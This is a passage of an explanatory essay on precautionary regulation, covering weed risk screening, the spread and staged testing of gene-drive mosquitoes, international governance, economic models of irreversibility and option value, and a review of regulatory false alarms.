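Weeds may well exceed that ratio. Smith reports that weed control cost Australian farming more than A$3.3 billion a year in the late 1990s, and that about 1,100 foreign species were on weed lists, which works out to roughly A$3 million per species. At a ratio of 5.4, a harmless plant would have to earn more than about A$550,000 a year for refusing it to be a mistake. The average is crude, since a few weeds probably account for most of the cost, but many introduced plants earn nothing. Of 463 grasses and legumes that scientists introduced as pasture for northern Australia, 13 percent became weeds, while fewer than 1 percent proved useful without causing weed problems.

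A nursery earns money from a new plant long before the plant becomes a weed, and this delay weakens the case for refusal. If the costs arrive fifty years after the benefits, and the regulator discounts the future at 3 percent a year, the break-even ratio rises from 5.4 to about 24.

The ratio also treats all refused plants alike, though a plant that scores 20 is much more likely to become a weed than one that scores 7. A regulator should set the cut-off based on the plants closest to it. If a weed costs 20 times as much as a harmless plant earns, it is better to refuse any plant with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8 percent) of becoming a weed. A screen can save money overall even if some of the lowest-scoring plants it refuses would have been better admitted.

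Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007) addressed the concern that screening excludes many profitable plants for every invader it stops. In *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, they compared the value of the trade lost to Australia's screening with the damage it prevents, over periods from 10 to 500 years, and found a net benefit. *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006) reports that they used low estimates of the financial damage and an accuracy of nearly 90 percent. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* estimates the saving at up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years.

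The low damage estimates make the result more convincing, but the accuracy figure comes from the kind of test that Lonsdale criticised. The benefit would be smaller if the screen refused many more harmless plants in practice. A later study of imported reptiles and amphibians nevertheless reached a similar conclusion for the United States. UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* gives a net benefit of about $54,000 to $141,000 per species, assuming that species that become established do moderate damage.

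### What the method needs

Pheloung could calibrate his score because people had been moving plants around the world for centuries and botanists had recorded many of the results. Regulators of newer organisms have far fewer records. *Applying a weed risk assessment approach to GM crops* argues that the only way to show that a risk assessment method is reliable is to compare its predictions with what happened, which is difficult for genetically modified plants because regulators have assessed so few.

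Even for plants, Smith notes, Australia kept no reliable list of species that arrived but failed to establish themselves. Nearly all the test species had survived in the wild, so the tests show how well the score separates weeds from other survivors, but provide little evidence about the many plants that would have died out anyway.

The link between a trait and harm must also hold for the plants that arrive next. Smith found that the link varied by plant family. Among legumes, the score correctly identified only 40 percent of the weeds and 28 percent of the harmless species. In the daisy and grass families, it accepted none of the harmless species on the published lists. Many of Australia's older weeds came from Europe and the Mediterranean, while recent imports have mostly been ornamental plants from Africa and the Americas. A score that works on the older weeds may therefore work less well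 on recent imports.

The hardest plant to judge is one with no record of being a weed elsewhere. If people have planted it in many countries and it has never escaped, that is evidence of safety, and the system can subtract points for it. But there may be no weed reports simply because nobody has grown the plant outside its native range. The system then adds no points for a bad record, and the assessor has to rely on the plant's traits.

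Miconia shows how much then depends on those traits. In 1937, before it reached Tahiti, it would have lacked the four points for its record there and probably two more for having settled outside its native range. That would have left 8 points, enough for rejection, but only if the assessor had known everything botanists later learned about the tree. Two missing answers could have lowered its score to 6, putting it in the undecided group, but officials would still have kept it out for the time being.

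Wrong answers would have been more dangerous. Lonsdale points out that assessors in the tests often used measurements from places a plant had already invaded, where it can grow far more vigorously than at home among its natural enemies. On several questions, including those on seed production and regrowth, a mistaken "no" scores −1 instead of +1. Four such mistakes would have reduced Miconia's score from 8 to 0, and the system would have accepted the plant.

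## Gathering evidence in stages before anything irreversible happens

Australian assessors can look up how a plant has behaved in other countries, but engineered gene drives have no such record, because nobody was known to have released one into the wild by late 2026. Smith's objection to field trials of possible weeds applies even more strongly to gene drives, because a few escaped insects might be enough to start one spreading. Researchers therefore test in stages: they begin in sealed laboratories, move on to organisms that cannot persist outdoors, and leave the drive itself until last.

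### How a homing drive copies itself

Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome and pass one, chosen at random, to each offspring. A homing drive is a stretch of DNA that raises its own odds of being inherited. It holds the instructions for Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA, and for a guide molecule that leads Cas9 to one specific sequence. Researchers insert the drive into that sequence on one chromosome. In the cells that produce sperm and eggs, Cas9 then cuts the same sequence on the other chromosome. The cell usually repairs the cut by copying the chromosome that has the drive, so both chromosomes end up with it.

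Sometimes the cell just rejoins the cut ends. This can alter the sequence so that the guide no longer matches it, which makes that copy of the gene resistant to the drive.

Let q be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive, and c the share of carriers' natural copies that it converts. If the insects mate at random, a share q² of them have two copies of the drive and 2q(1 − q) have one. Those with one copy pass it to a share (1 + c)/2 of their offspring. If the drive does not reduce survival or fertility, its share in the next generation is

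q' = q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + c)/2 = q + c·q(1 − q).

With c = 0, the share never changes, as for an ordinary gene. With c = 0.9, an insect with one copy passes it to 95 percent of its offspring, which is consistent with the "more than 90 percent" that GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) gives for gene drives in general. If the drive's share starts at 1 percent, it rises above 90 percent in the ninth generation.

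| Generation | Share of gene copies with the drive (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 21.9% |
| 7 | 58.4% |
| 9 | 94.5% |

Malaria mosquitoes can go through ten or more generations a year where they breed year-round. Using a weaker drive or a smaller release doesn't delay the spread much. A drive that converts only half the natural copies still makes up more than 90 percent of the copies in the population by the fifteenth generation. Starting the stronger drive at 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent adds about seven generations. The formula assumes one well-mixed population, so it is more accurate for a village than for a continent.

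A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. While a drive is rare, nearly all its carriers have one copy, so its share of the population's genes grows each generation by a factor of (1 + c)(1 − s), where c is the fraction of ordinary gene copies the drive converts in those carriers and s is the share of offspring a carrier loses because of the drive. With c = 0.9, the drive spreads if s is below about 47 percent. Researchers can use this to build a suppression drive, which reduces or eliminates a population by spreading a harmful change through it. A modification drive leaves mosquitoes alive but spreads a gene that stops them from carrying the malaria parasite.

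### Drives with a threshold and drives that fade

Some gene drives spread only once they are common enough to pass a threshold. In one design, insects that inherit engineered chromosomes from one parent and natural ones from the other have few healthy offspring. When either purely engineered or purely natural insects are rare, they nearly always mate with the other type, so their numbers decline. If the two types are equally fit, the one that makes up more than half the population replaces the other. People could reverse such a drive by releasing enough natural insects to push it back below the threshold.

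The best field evidence for a threshold comes from *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives in insect cells and passes from mothers to their offspring. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, her eggs die. Suppose infection reduces a female's offspring by 20 percent. Uninfected females lose a share of their eggs equal to the share of males that are infected. When more than 20 percent of males are infected, uninfected females therefore have fewer offspring than infected ones, and the bacterium spreads. Below 20 percent, it dies out.

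In 2011, researchers released *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that carries dengue, infected with the bacterium *Wolbachia* in two communities near Cairns. Within months, nearly all the local *Aedes aegypti* were infected. In 2013, the team released more infected mosquitoes in three areas inside Cairns. The bacterium spread outwards from the two larger areas by 100 to 200 metres a year. In the smallest, about a tenth of a square kilometre, the infection rate collapsed as uninfected mosquitoes kept arriving from the surrounding streets.

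Other designs die out on their own. A split drive separates the Cas9 gene from the part that copies itself. Offspring inherit the Cas9 gene at the ordinary rate, so if it reduces its carriers' offspring by 10 percent, its share falls to about an eighth of the starting level in twenty generations. The copying stops once the gene is gone. A daisy-chain drive extends this to several elements. The first drives the second and the second drives the third, but nothing drives the first, so the elements disappear in turn. These designs limit the danger but require bigger or repeated releases, which makes them expensive to use against a disease that affects most of a continent.

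### Escapes and reversal drives

A rough calculation shows why laboratories worry about single insects. Suppose each mosquito leaves two surviving offspring on average, with ordinary random variation. An escaped carrier with c = 0.9 then passes the drive to an average of 1.9 of them, and the chance that its line dies out is about 23 percent. With five escapees, the chance that every line dies out is below 1 in 1,000. Real mosquitoes vary far more in how many offspring they leave, and laboratory strains often do badly outdoors, so escaped lines would die out more often than this calculation suggests.

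Charleston Noble and colleagues (2018) made more careful estimates in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations*. Their models used copying rates measured in laboratories and included resistance, which other scientists had argued would stop these drives before they got far. In one set of simulations, 15 carriers entered a wild population of 500, and the drive usually invaded even when it converted only half the natural copies. The drive spread widely before resistance stopped it from reaching every insect, and a low rate of migration was enough to carry it to neighbouring populations.

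The paper advised using self-spreading drives only where people want to change every wild population of a species, as they may with malaria mosquitoes. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who had helped to propose these drives in 2014, was a co-author. In 2017 he had said it was a mistake to suggest them for conservation, where the aim might be to remove rats from New Zealand without affecting rats elsewhere.

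Researchers have proposed stopping a gene drive with a reversal drive, a second drive that cuts and overwrites the first. This worked in yeast. But in a 2017 modelling study, Michael Vella and colleagues found that several designs would not reliably eliminate the first drive. Both drives and the natural gene could persist together, with their shares rising and falling. Another team has built mosquitoes with a protein that disables Cas9, and these stopped a suppression drive in cages. In the wild, a remedy would have to catch up with a drive that was already spreading. It would also leave engineered DNA in the population, and it could not bring back mosquitoes that had already disappeared.

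### What each stage has to show

Testing usually moves from the laboratory to tightly controlled field trials before any release. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, endorsed both steps for gene drives in *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), but found too little evidence to support releasing any gene-drive organism. The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) sets out a similar sequence, with a decision at each step on whether to continue. Drug regulators work in much the same way, and some AI developers give a model to a few testers before a wider release.

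| Stage | What researchers test | Evidence needed to go on | Can they still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Small caged populations behind several barriers | The drive passes on at the expected rate, and the insects are no better at carrying disease | Yes, by killing the stock |
| Large cages | Mosquitoes of mixed ages in a more natural setting | The population changes as the models predicted, over many generations | Yes, unless some escape |
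| Confined or self-limiting field release | Sterile or short-lived strains, or releases at an isolated site | Survival, movement and disappearance match the forecast, monitoring works, and regulators and residents agree | Usually, if the strain dies out by itself |
| Open release | The drive, first in a few places | Fewer people fall ill, and monitoring finds no serious side effects | Probably not |

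At each stage, somebody has to decide how safe is safe enough. In 2018, a working group led by Stephanie James suggested that gene-drive mosquitoes should do no more harm to human health than wild mosquitoes of the same kind, and no more harm to the ecosystem than other methods of mosquito control. The comparison with other methods is sensible because spraying insecticide also kills other insects. But measuring harm to the ecosystem requires data that a laboratory can't produce.

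The third stage is difficult for a self-spreading drive because the site must be one the insects cannot leave. Researchers at the University of California have studied São Tomé and Príncipe, islands more than 200 kilometres off the African coast, as a possible site. Their distance from the mainland makes escape less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the Sahel, Diana Huestis and colleagues (2019) caught malaria mosquitoes in nets hung from balloons up to 290 metres above the ground, and estimated that the wind could carry some of them up to 300 kilometres in a night. Mosquitoes also travel on ships and aircraft.

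To find out whether a product reduces malaria, researchers normally compare villages that receive it with villages that don't. In the fourth stage, a gene drive that spreads will eventually reach the comparison villages, so researchers have limited time to measure the difference.

### The cage trials

Cage trials can expose a bad design. An early suppression drive from Imperial College London disabled a gene that female mosquitoes need to reproduce. The drive spread for several generations, then became less common as resistant versions of the gene took over. These versions still worked, so females carrying them had a large advantage over the others.

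The same group then chose a target where resistance was less likely to develop. Kyros Kyrou and colleagues (2018) aimed a drive at *doublesex*, a gene that guides sexual development, in a part of the gene that only females use. Females with two copies of the drive develop partly as males and cannot bite or lay eggs. Females with one copy remain fertile, and males with one or two copies are normal, so both can keep spreading the drive. The target sequence hardly varies among wild mosquitoes in Africa, probably because most changes to it would leave females sterile.

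Kyrou's team set up two cages of 600 *Anopheles gambiae*, the main malaria mosquito in much of Africa. In each cage, 150 males had one copy of the drive, so it started in 12.5 percent of the gene copies. Every mosquito carried the drive after seven generations in one cage and eleven in the other. Both populations then collapsed for lack of eggs. The researchers found some altered target sequences, but none that both resisted the drive and kept females fertile.

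These cages were small, and the researchers replaced each generation with the next in a single step. Andrew Hammond and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in Italy in much larger indoor cages, where mosquitoes of different ages lived together. Artificial sunsets and places to rest and swarm encouraged more natural mating. The drive eliminated every treated population within a year, again without selecting for resistance. The team also used the results to correct its model of how the mosquitoes lived and died. Correcting the model is the most useful purpose of a larger cage, since any forecast for a real village will come from such a model.

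### From sterile males to the halt in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College and funded mostly by the Gates Foundation, planned to release sterile male mosquitoes first, then fertile males whose offspring are mostly male, and only then mosquitoes with a gene drive. The second strain has a gene that damages the X chromosome in developing sperm, so few daughters are born. Without a drive, only about half of the offspring inherit the gene, and it gradually disappears.

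The first step took place on 1 July 2019 in Bana, a village in western Burkina Faso. The team released about 6,400 sterile modified males, together with unmodified brothers for comparison, and dusted them with coloured powder to identify them when recaptured. Franck Yao and colleagues reported in 2022 that the modified males died sooner and moved less than their brothers, and estimated that Bana had 28,000 to 37,000 wild males at the time.

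This release tested whether the team could rear, transport and track the insects, and whether a regulator and a village would agree to the work. Nobody expected it to reduce malaria. It also showed that a forecast based on the modified males' health in the laboratory would have been too optimistic, because they lived only a short time once released. Since the insects were sterile, the release could not provide evidence on how a gene drive spreads.

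The second step began in August 2025, when the team released males of the second strain in another village, Souroukoudingan, with approval from Burkina Faso's biosafety agency. Within two weeks, despite no known safety failure, the military government ordered Target Malaria to stop all its work in the country and said that the remaining mosquitoes would be destroyed. Local groups had campaigned against the project for years, and false stories about it had spread online.

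The government's order could still work because the second strain was self-limiting. The released mosquitoes would die, and their modified descendants would dwindle over the following generations. If the government had changed its mind after the release of a gene drive, it could have closed the laboratory but not stopped the spread. The halt set the research back, but it is also a good argument for doing the steps in this order, because a government can withdraw permission at any stage for reasons that no experiment would predict.

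The company Oxitec has released self-limiting mosquitoes that carry no gene drive in Djibouti since 2024. In LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*, the epidemiologist Jackie Cook says she expects a study there to inform larger ones.

In Tanzania, scientists at the Ifakara Health Institute and Imperial College reported in late 2025 that they had built a mosquito strain that hinders malaria parasites taken from infected local children. The strain can act as a modification drive only if researchers add Cas9 from a second strain, so escaped mosquitoes could not have started a drive. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports support for the approach at a national health research conference in June 2026.

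### What governments have agreed

The main international rules come from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. In their November 2018 decision *Synthetic biology*, its members called on governments to apply a precautionary approach to gene drives, "taking into account the current uncertainties". Under the decision, governments should consider a release, including an experimental one, only after a scientifically sound risk assessment of that case and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, they should also seek the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

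Both sides welcomed this wording, a sign of how much it left open. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that groups calling for a moratorium hailed the decision. One of them was ETC Group, which monitors new technologies. Its co-director Jim Thomas says in Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* that the decision lets local communities "step on the brakes". Supporters of the research could answer that it allows releases under certain conditions. The decision prohibits releases by default until someone has assessed the risk, but lets each government decide how much evidence is enough.

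Assessors had little to guide them until October 2024, when members of the convention's Cartagena Protocol, which covers modified organisms, met in Colombia and welcomed new guidance on assessing gene drives case by case. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024) calls the guidance "voluntary" throughout, and invites governments to use it and report whether it helped. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024), from a group that supports the research, praised the guidance as balanced, partly because it lets assessors count benefits to human health as well as risks.

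The critics were more unhappy with a separate decision on synthetic biology, the wider field that includes gene drives. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) called it "disappointingly hollow" in *COP16*, published by the campaign group Third World Network. They objected that governments had not explicitly continued the process they set up only two years earlier to scan for and assess new technologies.

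The question of a moratorium came up again in October 2025 at the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups. Members adopted a policy of judging uses of synthetic biology case by case. By a single vote, they rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species, including those with gene drives. IUCN votes do not bind governments.

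A year later the convention's members met in Yerevan, Armenia, with a draft that was still disputed. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) uses square brackets to mark the wording that governments had not settled in August. They disagreed about whether to "remind" or "urge" countries to take a precautionary approach, and whether to set up another expert group or declare that none was needed. A footnote tied "precautionary" to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, so even "urge" would have rested on the weak version of the principle.

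The conference ended on 31 October 2026 with decisions on synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Neither that press release nor the list of key outcomes in Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) mentions gene drives, so it is very unlikely that governments agreed to ban them. An article listed in Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on Biodiversity and Traditional Knowledge* (2026) reports that experts are to develop the next guidance for modified fish.

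These rules have a gap that matters more for a gene drive than for any other modified organism. Under the Cartagena Protocol, an exporter needs a country's agreement before first sending it a modified organism for release. If an organism crosses the border by itself and might do significant harm, the country it came from must notify and consult its neighbours but does not need their prior permission. A country could therefore follow its own procedures carefully and still release a gene drive that spreads through the region without its neighbours' agreement.

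### What a cage cannot rehearse

The stages before an open release mostly provide evidence about the gene drive's mechanism. The largest uncertainties are evolutionary and ecological, and resolving them would take larger populations and more time than any cage trial allows.

Resistance is the clearest example. If researchers examine n mosquitoes and find no resistant mutation, they can be 95 percent confident only that such mutations occur in fewer than about 3 in n. Kyrou's two cages held roughly 10,000 mosquitoes over the whole experiment, so the results could not rule out a rate of 1 in 4,000. If the true rate were one in a million, the cages would have had a 1 percent chance of producing a resistant mosquito, while a wild population of 10 million would produce about ten in every generation. One resistant mosquito could be enough for resistance to spread, because resistant females can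 breed while the drive makes others sterile.

For a suppression drive, resistance would mostly mean that the mosquito population recovers and the money is lost. The same drive would also no longer work on that population, so a premature release could make a good target site useless for later drives. Researchers can reduce this risk by targeting two or more sites in the genome at once. If resistance at each of two sites arises independently in one mosquito in a million, resistance at both would arise in about one in a trillion. But the mutations may not be independent, and cage trials cannot verify a rate that low.

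The drive could also reach other species. *Anopheles gambiae* interbreeds with several close relatives, and Target Malaria would welcome spread into those that carry malaria. DNA can also pass between more distantly related species. In the twentieth century, a piece of DNA called the P element, which copies itself within the genome, entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from a distant relative and spread around the world in a few decades. More recently it entered a third species. A homing drive is much less likely to make such a crossing, because it needs a matching target and does not jump between chromosomes as the P element does. But keeping flies in a laboratory for a year could not have revealed the P element's move into the third species.

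Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence for ecological effects. A 2019 review by Tilly Collins and colleagues found no predator that depends on *Anopheles gambiae*. One East African spider prefers mosquitoes full of blood, but it eats other prey too. Decades of insecticide use have also reduced malaria mosquitoes in many places without any known ecological collapse, although spraying stops when funding ends. This evidence is much better than anything the sugar bureau had about the cane toad, but it mostly describes temporary, local losses of mosquitoes. A suppression drive might make those losses permanent across much of Africa.

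Staged testing therefore works best at rejecting bad candidates. It identified the early drive that led to resistance, and the Bana release showed that a strain was weaker outdoors than indoor tests could show. But a candidate that passes every earlier stage still reaches the last one with no evidence of how a self-spreading drive behaves in the wild. Noble and colleagues raised this problem with the National Academies' plan. If a small field trial of such a drive can start an invasion, the plan's third stage already amounts to an open release.

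### Release, delay or moratorium

Supporters accept that the last step, release into the wild, is a leap, but they don't think this is a reason to rule it out. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so waiting is not a safe default, and in their view no applicant could ever be certain about what will happen in the wild. Some think the evidence is already good enough. Pueyo (2026), in *Weapons of Mosquito Destruction*, argues that people could eradicate malaria and any species of mosquito now if they wanted to. That claim goes well beyond the cage results, which cover only one species, kept indoors. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues more cautiously that the drives could transform the fight against malaria, but that countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks.

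Supporters of a moratorium reply that the people who would live with the result could not withdraw from it. Consent from one village means little if the drive reaches the next country, and most of the evidence comes from teams whose funders want the technology to succeed. Third World Network argues that without thorough independent assessment, developing countries could end up taking part in other people's plans without the information to judge them. Unlike DuPont with PFOA, Target Malaria has published its results and worked under a national regulator, but independent laboratories could still repeat the cage trials at modest cost.

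The strength of the case for a moratorium depends on what would end it. A ban on open releases alone would delay little at present, because no team has finished the earlier stages. The IUCN motion went further and would have covered all engineered wild species, including strains that die out by themselves. Such a ban would stop field trials that could answer some of the critics' questions, and it could last indefinitely because the missing evidence would never be collected. A better moratorium would set the conditions for lifting it in advance, such as a certain number of generations in cages run by an independent laboratory, and agreement from every country the drive is likely to reach within a set number of years.

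A split drive could also make the last step smaller. Researchers could build a strain that targets the same *doublesex* sequence but whose Cas9 gene gradually disappears from the population, release it at one site, and measure how often the drive copies itself in wild mosquitoes and how quickly resistance appears. If the results were bad, they could stop releasing mosquitoes and wait for the drive to disappear. Such a trial would cover perhaps ten or twenty generations, while a self-spreading drive might go through several hundred before anyone could be sure of its effects.

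## Weighing delay against release

A trial of a split drive could take a year or two. If the finished drive would have saved lives, people it could have saved will die during the trial. Regulators face a similar trade-off whenever they hold back a useful plant, chemical or medicine to learn more about it, and economists have worked out when the delay is worthwhile.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards and whose future value was uncertain. Officials who compare only building now with never building overlook the option to leave the land alone and decide when they know more. This option makes preservation worth more, even to someone indifferent to risk. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

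Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 10 this year and 10 next year, but has a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of 150. A regulator can approve it now, or wait a year and perhaps find out whether it is harmful.

| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −130 | 5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 10 | −140 | −5 |
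| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now is worth 5 on average, but waiting to learn the truth is worth 9. By waiting, the regulator gives up the first year's benefit of 10 but avoids a 10 percent chance of losing 140, an expected loss of 14. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applies the same rule to businesses, which should make an irreversible investment only when delaying it costs more than the information is expected to be worth.

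Economists measure this gain in two ways that are easy to confuse. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. Here it is 9, because waiting is worth 9 with the information and 0 without it. The other measure, the net value of waiting, is only 4, because the regulator gives up an immediate release worth 5.

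If the regulator learns nothing by waiting, a release next year would lose 5 on average, so the best choice after waiting is never to release, which is worth 0. Releasing now would have been better. Delay is worthwhile only when the regulator can learn something without the release. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that uncertainty and irreversibility aren't enough to justify delay without a chance to gather new information.

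The decision also depends on the size of the possible loss. With the other numbers unchanged, releasing now is better than waiting if the loss is below 110, even when waiting would reveal the truth. If the loss is above 200, the release is expected to do more harm than good, and the regulator should refuse it even if nobody will ever learn more. The value of waiting changes the decision only when the loss is between 110 and 200.

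Real tests also miss some dangers. If a test never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the harmful releases, waiting is worth 2, less than releasing now. The test has to catch about 71 percent of them before waiting becomes the better choice. Cage trials of a gene drive might catch that share of faults in its copying, but probably not of ecological harms.

### When learning justifies less caution

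A regulator often has to decide how much of something to allow, such as emissions of a chemical. Economists have found that expecting to learn more about a chemical is not always a reason to use less of it now. In 1980 Larry Epstein worked out a general mathematical condition for when better information in the future should reduce an activity today, but it is often inconclusive for pollutants that build up.

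*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies this case with a model in which people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has built up. It compares two societies with the same beliefs about the danger, only one of which expects to learn more before deciding how much to consume later.

Expecting to learn more about a danger has two opposite effects on how much a society holds back now. The society can adjust its later consumption to the true danger, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to hold back. But its later consumption will also depend on what it learns, and that added uncertainty gives it a reason to hold back. The second effect is stronger if people are prudent enough relative to their dislike of risk.

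Let v(c) be the well-being that people get from consuming an amount c, with v′, v″ and v‴ its first three derivatives. Economists measure risk aversion as A = −v″/v′ and prudence as P = −v‴/v″, which reflects how much more people save when their future becomes less certain. For small risks, or dangers with only two possible levels, Gollier and colleagues found that better information justifies using less of the product now if and only if

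P > 2A.

For one standard family of formulas for v, this is true only of people who would accept an even chance of doubling or halving everything they consume. Anyone who would refuse that bet, which seems the more cautious choice, should use more of the product now if better information is coming. Some published estimates of people's attitudes to risk imply that they would accept the bet, and others imply that they would refuse it.

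The effect can be large. In one numerical example with people who would take the bet, the prospect of better information cut the best level of current use from 10 to 4. When people also could not remove the product faster than it broke down naturally, the best level fell below 2. For people who would refuse the bet, irreversibility favoured less use now but the prospect of better information favoured more, so the two together could raise or lower the best level.

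Later work is somewhat more favourable to caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that irreversibility justifies keeping options open in more situations than economists had recognised, though not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. These results don't change the simple example above, where the release is all or nothing, but they do mean that "we will know more later" is a weaker argument for cutting a chemical's emissions by a certain amount than for postponing the release of a gene drive.

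Prevention can be irreversible too. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that a company that has installed pollution controls cannot quickly get its money back if the pollution turns out to do little damage. In his model, this made early precaution a mistake. If waiting in the example above required an unrecoverable expense of 5, its value would fall from 9 to 4, and releasing now would be better. A regulator who wants to keep options open should therefore prefer precautions that are easy to reverse, such as suspending a sale, which can resume in a day, over those that are hard to reverse, such as making a company rebuild its factory.

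### When somebody else will release anyway

A developer may argue that waiting is pointless because a competitor will release the same thing. Suppose two developers have the product from the example. Each benefits only from its own release, but if the product is harmful, the first release by either one causes both the full loss. A second release does no further damage. The table shows the average result for one developer.

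| This developer's choice | If the other waits | If the other releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and learn the truth | 9 | −5 |
| Release now | 5 | 5 |

Waiting is the better choice if the other developer also waits, but if the other releases, waiting gives up the first year's benefit without preventing the harm. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance that the other will release is below about 29 percent. The chance that at least one competitor will release rises quickly with the number of competitors. With ten competitors who each have an independent 5 percent chance of releasing, it is 40 percent.

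Both developers do best if both wait, so an agreement could work if each could check that the other was keeping to it. The agreement would be much more fragile if the first to release gained an advantage. If releasing alone earned an extra 5, it would be worth 10 and would beat waiting whatever the other did. The developers would then need an enforceable rule. This fits Gollier and Treich's (2003) explanation of why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global.

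The argument is much weaker from the public's point of view. If the public benefits equally from either developer's product, a competitor's release is worth the same to it as this developer's, an average of 5. Waiting is then worth 9 if the competitor also waits and 5 if it doesn't, so waiting is never worse than releasing now. A likely release by somebody else reduces what a delay can achieve, but doesn't make the delay harmful. It also lowers the marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what is already available.

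A regulator should ask for evidence that someone else's release is coming, since a developer who wants to go ahead has an incentive to claim it is. When harm stays local, an earlier release elsewhere can make waiting more valuable, because the regulator can learn from the damage there. Australian officials, for example, judge plants partly by what they did in other countries.

### How often early action was a mistake

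The example assumes a 10 percent chance of harm. If regulators tend to see danger in harmless things, the true chance may be much lower, and many delays will not be justified. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) examine how governments responded to early signs of danger. Most of the cases are real hazards that governments did not act on in time. For the 2001 volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

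*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the second volume, looked for such examples. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. On the scale they used, high confidence starts at 67 percent. A decision to study a risk further did not count as regulation.

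They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. For each case they consulted scientific reviews by international bodies, or national reviews and journal articles where there were none. A count of the cases they list gives these results:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
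| Nobody had regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting against one risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four false alarms was a warning label that the United States required on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but, according to most scientists, not in people. Another was the American food regulator's long reluctance to approve irradiated food. The third was a 1971 decision to plant extra maize because of a crop disease that did far less damage than expected.

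The fourth, a mass vaccination in 1976, led to deaths. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the 1918 virus, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Other officials thought distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957, when massive outbreaks began when only about a quarter of the doses had been given.

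About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December the government's disease control centre had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. It was several times as common among vaccinated people as among others. Two studies during the preparations had suggested that the virus was mild. Storing the vaccine would have kept the choice open, since nobody can take back an injection. But an outbreak like that of 1918 could have killed far more people than the vaccine did, so the decision was not obviously foolish.

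Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses. Their evidence can't establish this, because most of their cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, who chose them to make a point. Four out of 88 is therefore not an error rate for all early actions by regulators. The critics' case is weaker because so few of their own examples held up, but books like these would rarely mention a harmless product that a regulator had quietly refused.

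The definition also keeps the number low. If all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each of them, there would be 36 false alarms instead of four. Some may well prove harmful. One of the 32 was the claim that Teflon causes health problems, which looks stronger now that PFOA is classified as carcinogenic. An earlier version of the study appeared as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that Hansen and colleagues had used "questionable criteria" to label many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

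False alarms are common in some kinds of regulation, such as plant screening, where they can still be worth accepting if weeds do enough damage. The 88 cases mostly concern products and activities that people already had specific reasons to suspect. Border screening covers every new plant, so it will produce a larger share of false alarms.

Acting against a real risk can also be a mistake. Hansen and Tickner class DDT, which is on the list, as a real risk, but critics had complained that restricting it helped malaria to return. That complaint is about the people DDT would have protected, so evidence that DDT is harmful does not refute it.

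### Deaths during a delay

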